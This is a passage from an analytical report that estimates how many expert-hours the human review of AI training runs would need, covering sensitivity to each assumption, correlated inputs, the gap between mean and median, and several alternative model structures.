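The middle columns change one factor and keep the other three at their medians. If a developer knew redundancy and overhead exactly, and both were at their medians, the range for the total would shrink only from 9,000 to 43 million hours to about 10,000 to 39 million. Knowing the label count exactly would shrink it to between 52,000 and 7.2 million. EPA recommends running a test like this early, so that assessors can hold the unimportant inputs fixed and focus on the rest. The log-normal curve gives redundancy a 5% chance of being below 1, which is impossible because every labelled item has at least one reviewer, but redundancy has so little influence on the total that the error hardly matters.

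Each assumption's share of the variance depends on how wide the ranges are. Suppose better evidence narrowed the label count to between 10,000 and 100,000. The median total would still be 610,000 hours, but the label count's share of the variance would fall to 18% and review time's would rise to 72%. A reader who thinks one of the ranges is wrong would need to recalculate the shares before using them.

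Published work on post-training costs has tested much narrower ranges. Banerjee and colleagues varied their assumed price for a human preference label from $1.00 to $1.60 and found that their conclusions about human and AI data held for every model and task. This supports their result, but varying a price by a factor of 1.6 is a far easier test than varying a label count by a factor of 1,000.

### When more labels mean shorter reviews

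Treating label count and review time as independent is a poor assumption, because a limited budget forces a trade-off between them. A correlation measures this link on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and −1 means that one quantity falls by a fixed amount for each unit the other rises.

Suppose the logarithms of the two factors have a correlation of −0.8. With these ranges, a run with ten times as many labels would typically have reviews about 3.4 times shorter, so its judging hours would still triple. The correlation adds another term to the sum of squares in the formula:

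2 × (−0.8) × 6.91 × 4.61 ≈ −51

This lowers the sum from 72 to 21, and W falls from about 4,900 to about 100. The median total stays at 610,000 hours, but the 90% range narrows to between 61,000 and 6.1 million. An assumption about how two factors are correlated therefore removes more uncertainty than learning the exact value of either one.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Correlation between Cost Elements*, part of its cost-estimating guide, warns that analysts should never ignore correlation. It uses the example of an aircraft body whose parts tend to be expensive or cheap together. Adding a correlation of 0.9 between related parts moved the median cost only from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion, but raised the 80th percentile by $24 million. The same reasoning applies to an estimate that multiplies its inputs, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Positive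 correlation between the inputs widens the range of the estimate, while negative correlation narrows it.

In expert oversight, the correlation between label count and review time could be positive or negative. A fixed budget pushes them in opposite directions, but harder tasks could increase both. A developer moving from chatbot replies to medical research might need more labels, because there is more to teach, and longer reviews. GAO cites a US defence and space agency handbook that uses a default correlation of 0.3 when the actual value is unknown.

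| Correlation between label count and review time (in logs) | 90% range for the total | Chance of needing more than 7 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 61,000 to 6.1 million | 4% |
| −0.4 | 20,000 to 19 million | 12% |
| 0 | 9,000 to 43 million | 17% |
| 0.3 | 5,200 to 72 million | 20% |

Budget pressure is probably the stronger of the two forces within any one company, which favours the upper rows. But it also makes those rows a worse guide to how much oversight is needed. If reviews are short only because money ran out, the narrower range describes what developers would spend, and some runs in it would have too little oversight.

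A single correlation also doesn't fully describe how two quantities are related. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) list the belief that it does as a common myth in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories. They calculated how widely the sum of two numbers could vary if each was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. Knowing that the correlation was 0.5 hardly narrowed the possibilities at the extremes, because many different patterns produce the same correlation.

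The range of 61,000 to 6.1 million hours assumes that the correlation between label count and review time is equally strong across their whole ranges. The two could instead trade off in ordinary runs and rise together in rare ones, for example if a serious accident led a regulator to require slow reviews of a very large sample. The correlation might still be close to −0.8, but totals of tens of millions of hours would be more likely than the table suggests. Ferson and colleagues also point out that analysts often assume independence because it makes the arithmetic easy. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together gives a range of 600 hours to 625 million hours, which would be correct if all four factors always rose and fell together.

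### Why the mean is 28 times the median

If label count and review time are unlinked, the mean total is about 17 million hours, even though half of the possible totals are below 610,000. The formula is the one that related mean and median review times:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

The 90% range for the total's natural logarithm is 8.49 wide. A 90% range covers 3.29 standard deviations of a bell curve, so the logarithm's standard deviation, σ, is 8.49 / 3.29 = 2.58. The mean total is therefore e^(σ²/2) = e^3.33, or about 28, times the median.

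The mean exceeds the median because equal distances on a logarithmic scale are unequal in hours. A total of 6.1 million hours is as likely as one of 61,000, since each differs from the median by a factor of ten, but their average is 3.1 million, five times the median. More extreme pairs raise the mean further. There is only a 5% chance that the total is above 43 million hours, but totals that large contribute 82% of the mean. The total has about a 10% chance of exceeding the mean.

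Sandberg and colleagues found a far larger gap between mean and median when they used other researchers' guesses to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. They repeatedly picked a published value for each factor at random and multiplied the values together, which gave a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100.

Multiplying the means of independent factors gives the correct mean for the total, as *Making better estimates with scarce information* explains, but it doesn't show how the total is distributed. Here the means are 287,000 labels, 13.3 hours, 2.52 reviewers and an overhead of 1.78. Their product is 17 million hours, which a planner might mistake for the hours a typical run needs, although nine runs in ten would need less.

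The mean also depends heavily on the shape of the distribution assumed for each factor. EPA recommends trying different shapes when data are scarce. If each factor is instead distributed uniformly on a logarithmic scale within its stated range, the median total is still 610,000 hours and the 90% range is similar, at 11,000 to 35 million. But the mean falls from 17 million to 6.8 million, because this distribution excludes the most extreme values. Evidence about those values is usually the weakest, so the median and 90% range are more reliable than the mean.

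Simulation doesn't remove this problem. In a Monte Carlo analysis, a computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. With 10,000 repeats, the standard error of the mean would still be about 28% of the mean, because a few very large draws affect it so much. The median stabilizes after far fewer repeats. The EPA advises assessors to run more simulations than they think they need.

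If label count and review time have a correlation of −0.8, the mean falls to 1.6 million hours, less than three times the median. A spending limit has a roughly similar effect, since a developer that stopped paying at 7 million hours, whatever the run required, would use about 2.1 million on average. The median is the better guide to what a typical run would take, while the mean is more useful to someone who would have to pay for the worst cases. However, no company is likely to spend 43 million hours on a run without first looking for a cheaper method.

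### Ranges that are too narrow

People are usually too confident when they give 90% ranges, which contain the right answer less than half the time, Moore and Healy report in *Trouble With Overconfidence*. Splitting a question into parts may not fix this. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) asked people to estimate facts about animals, such as a tiger's lifespan or an elephant's brain weight, and to give 90% ranges. Some used a strategy inspired by Fermi, first estimating the same fact for two similar animals. The strategy improved their best guesses, but people's ranges were still too narrow.

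If the four ranges in this estimate were really 50% ranges, the 90% range for the total would run from about 20 hours to 19 billion. Neither end is believable, since InstructGPT alone took about 20,000 hours of mostly non-expert feedback, and 19 billion hours would occupy more than ten million people for a year. Common sense about budgets and workforces therefore limits the total better than the formula does. But the exercise is a reason to think the true total could quite easily fall outside the range of 9,000 to 43 million hours, perhaps because a new training method needs almost no expert labels.

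### Four changes to the model

Widening the ranges doesn't help if the calculation has the wrong structure, so EPA also recommends trying plausible alternative structures. The four alternatives below change how experts sample the work, how review time depends on the task, how much AI systems help, and how many runs a developer does each year. Their values are assumptions chosen to show where the answer changes, and no direct measurements support them.

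The budget is again 7 million expert-hours a year, the amount that $1 billion buys. A plan counts as affordable if its median total fits within that budget. The figure of $1 billion per developer came from the chief executive of Handshake. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that the company's annualised revenue from AI training is now nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million. That revenue comes from all its customers, so it is better evidence for the size of the market than for any one developer's budget. The last column uses a stricter limit of 700,000 hours, which assumes that only a tenth of the work bought is expert judgment.

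| Assumption | Median total per year | Chance of fitting 7 million hours | At 7 million hours | At 700,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, original ranges | 610,000 | 83% | Affordable | Barely affordable |
| Random sample to rule out 1 failure in 1,000 | 58,000 | Over 99% | Affordable | Affordable |
| Random sample to rule out 1 failure in 100,000 | 5.8 million | 55% | Barely affordable | Unaffordable |
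| Month-long tasks, review a constant fraction | 5.3 million | 54% | Barely affordable | Unaffordable |
| Month-long tasks, review a rising fraction | 18 million | 36% | Unaffordable | Unaffordable |
| AI help cuts review time tenfold | 61,000 | 97% | Affordable | Affordable |
| Ten runs a year | 6.1 million | 52% | Barely affordable | Unaffordable |

Suppose programs and AI graders supply every training label, and experts only check a random sample of outputs. At the median values for the other factors, each check takes 19.4 paid hours. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 checks that find no failures, or 58,000 hours. Ruling out 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 such checks, or 5.8 million hours. Using one reviewer per item would cut these totals by more than half. Having experts judge all 5.3 million episodes of a run the size of R1-Zero's would take 103 million hours, about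 15 times the budget. Sampling therefore keeps oversight within the budget unless the developer wants a very low failure rate in many separate fields. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 in each of 20 professions would take 116 million hours.

**Longer tasks.** Review time is the only assumption in the table that, changed alone, pushes the total above the 7 million hours available. If review takes a constant fraction of task time, a 160-hour task needs 43 hours of review and the total is 5.3 million hours. If the fraction rises with task length, the same task needs 144 hours of review and the total is 18 million. The total reaches 7 million when the average review takes 57 hours. That happens when tasks take about 210 hours (just over five working weeks) with a constant fraction, or about 72 hours (less than two weeks) with a rising one.

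A developer could respond by labelling fewer tasks. At 144 hours per review, 7 million hours would cover about 12,500 labels, which is still a large set for month-long projects. The result therefore shows only that developers can't keep the label count at 31,600 while review time grows that fast, and they may still be able to train models on such projects with fewer labels.

**AI help.** If AI tools let experts review ten times as fast with no loss of accuracy, and supporting work shrinks just as much, the median total falls to 61,000 hours. Supporting work probably wouldn't shrink that much, since recruiting a cardiologist takes the same time however fast they review. In the original estimate, judging takes about 350,000 hours and supporting work about 260,000. If only the judging shrinks, the total is about 290,000 hours, roughly half the original, and the overhead factor rises to about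 8, far outside its original range. Oversight is affordable either way, provided the tools don't make every reviewer miss the same errors.

Ten runs a year, with fresh labels for each, would take 6.1 million hours, and a twelfth run would exceed the budget. The calculation multiplies one run's uncertain total by ten because the runs share the same unknowns. If reviews average 50 hours in one run, they probably will in every run. Pay matters too, because the ten runs fit within $700 million of wages only if experts earn less than about $114 an hour on average. Reusing half the labels from one run to the next would reduce the total to 3.4 million hours.

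These changes could also happen together. Ten runs a year on month-long tasks would take 53 million hours if the review fraction stayed constant and 176 million if it rose. If AI help cut all the hours tenfold, the first total would fall to 5.3 million, which is within the budget, but the second would still be about 18 million, more than twice what $1 billion would buy.
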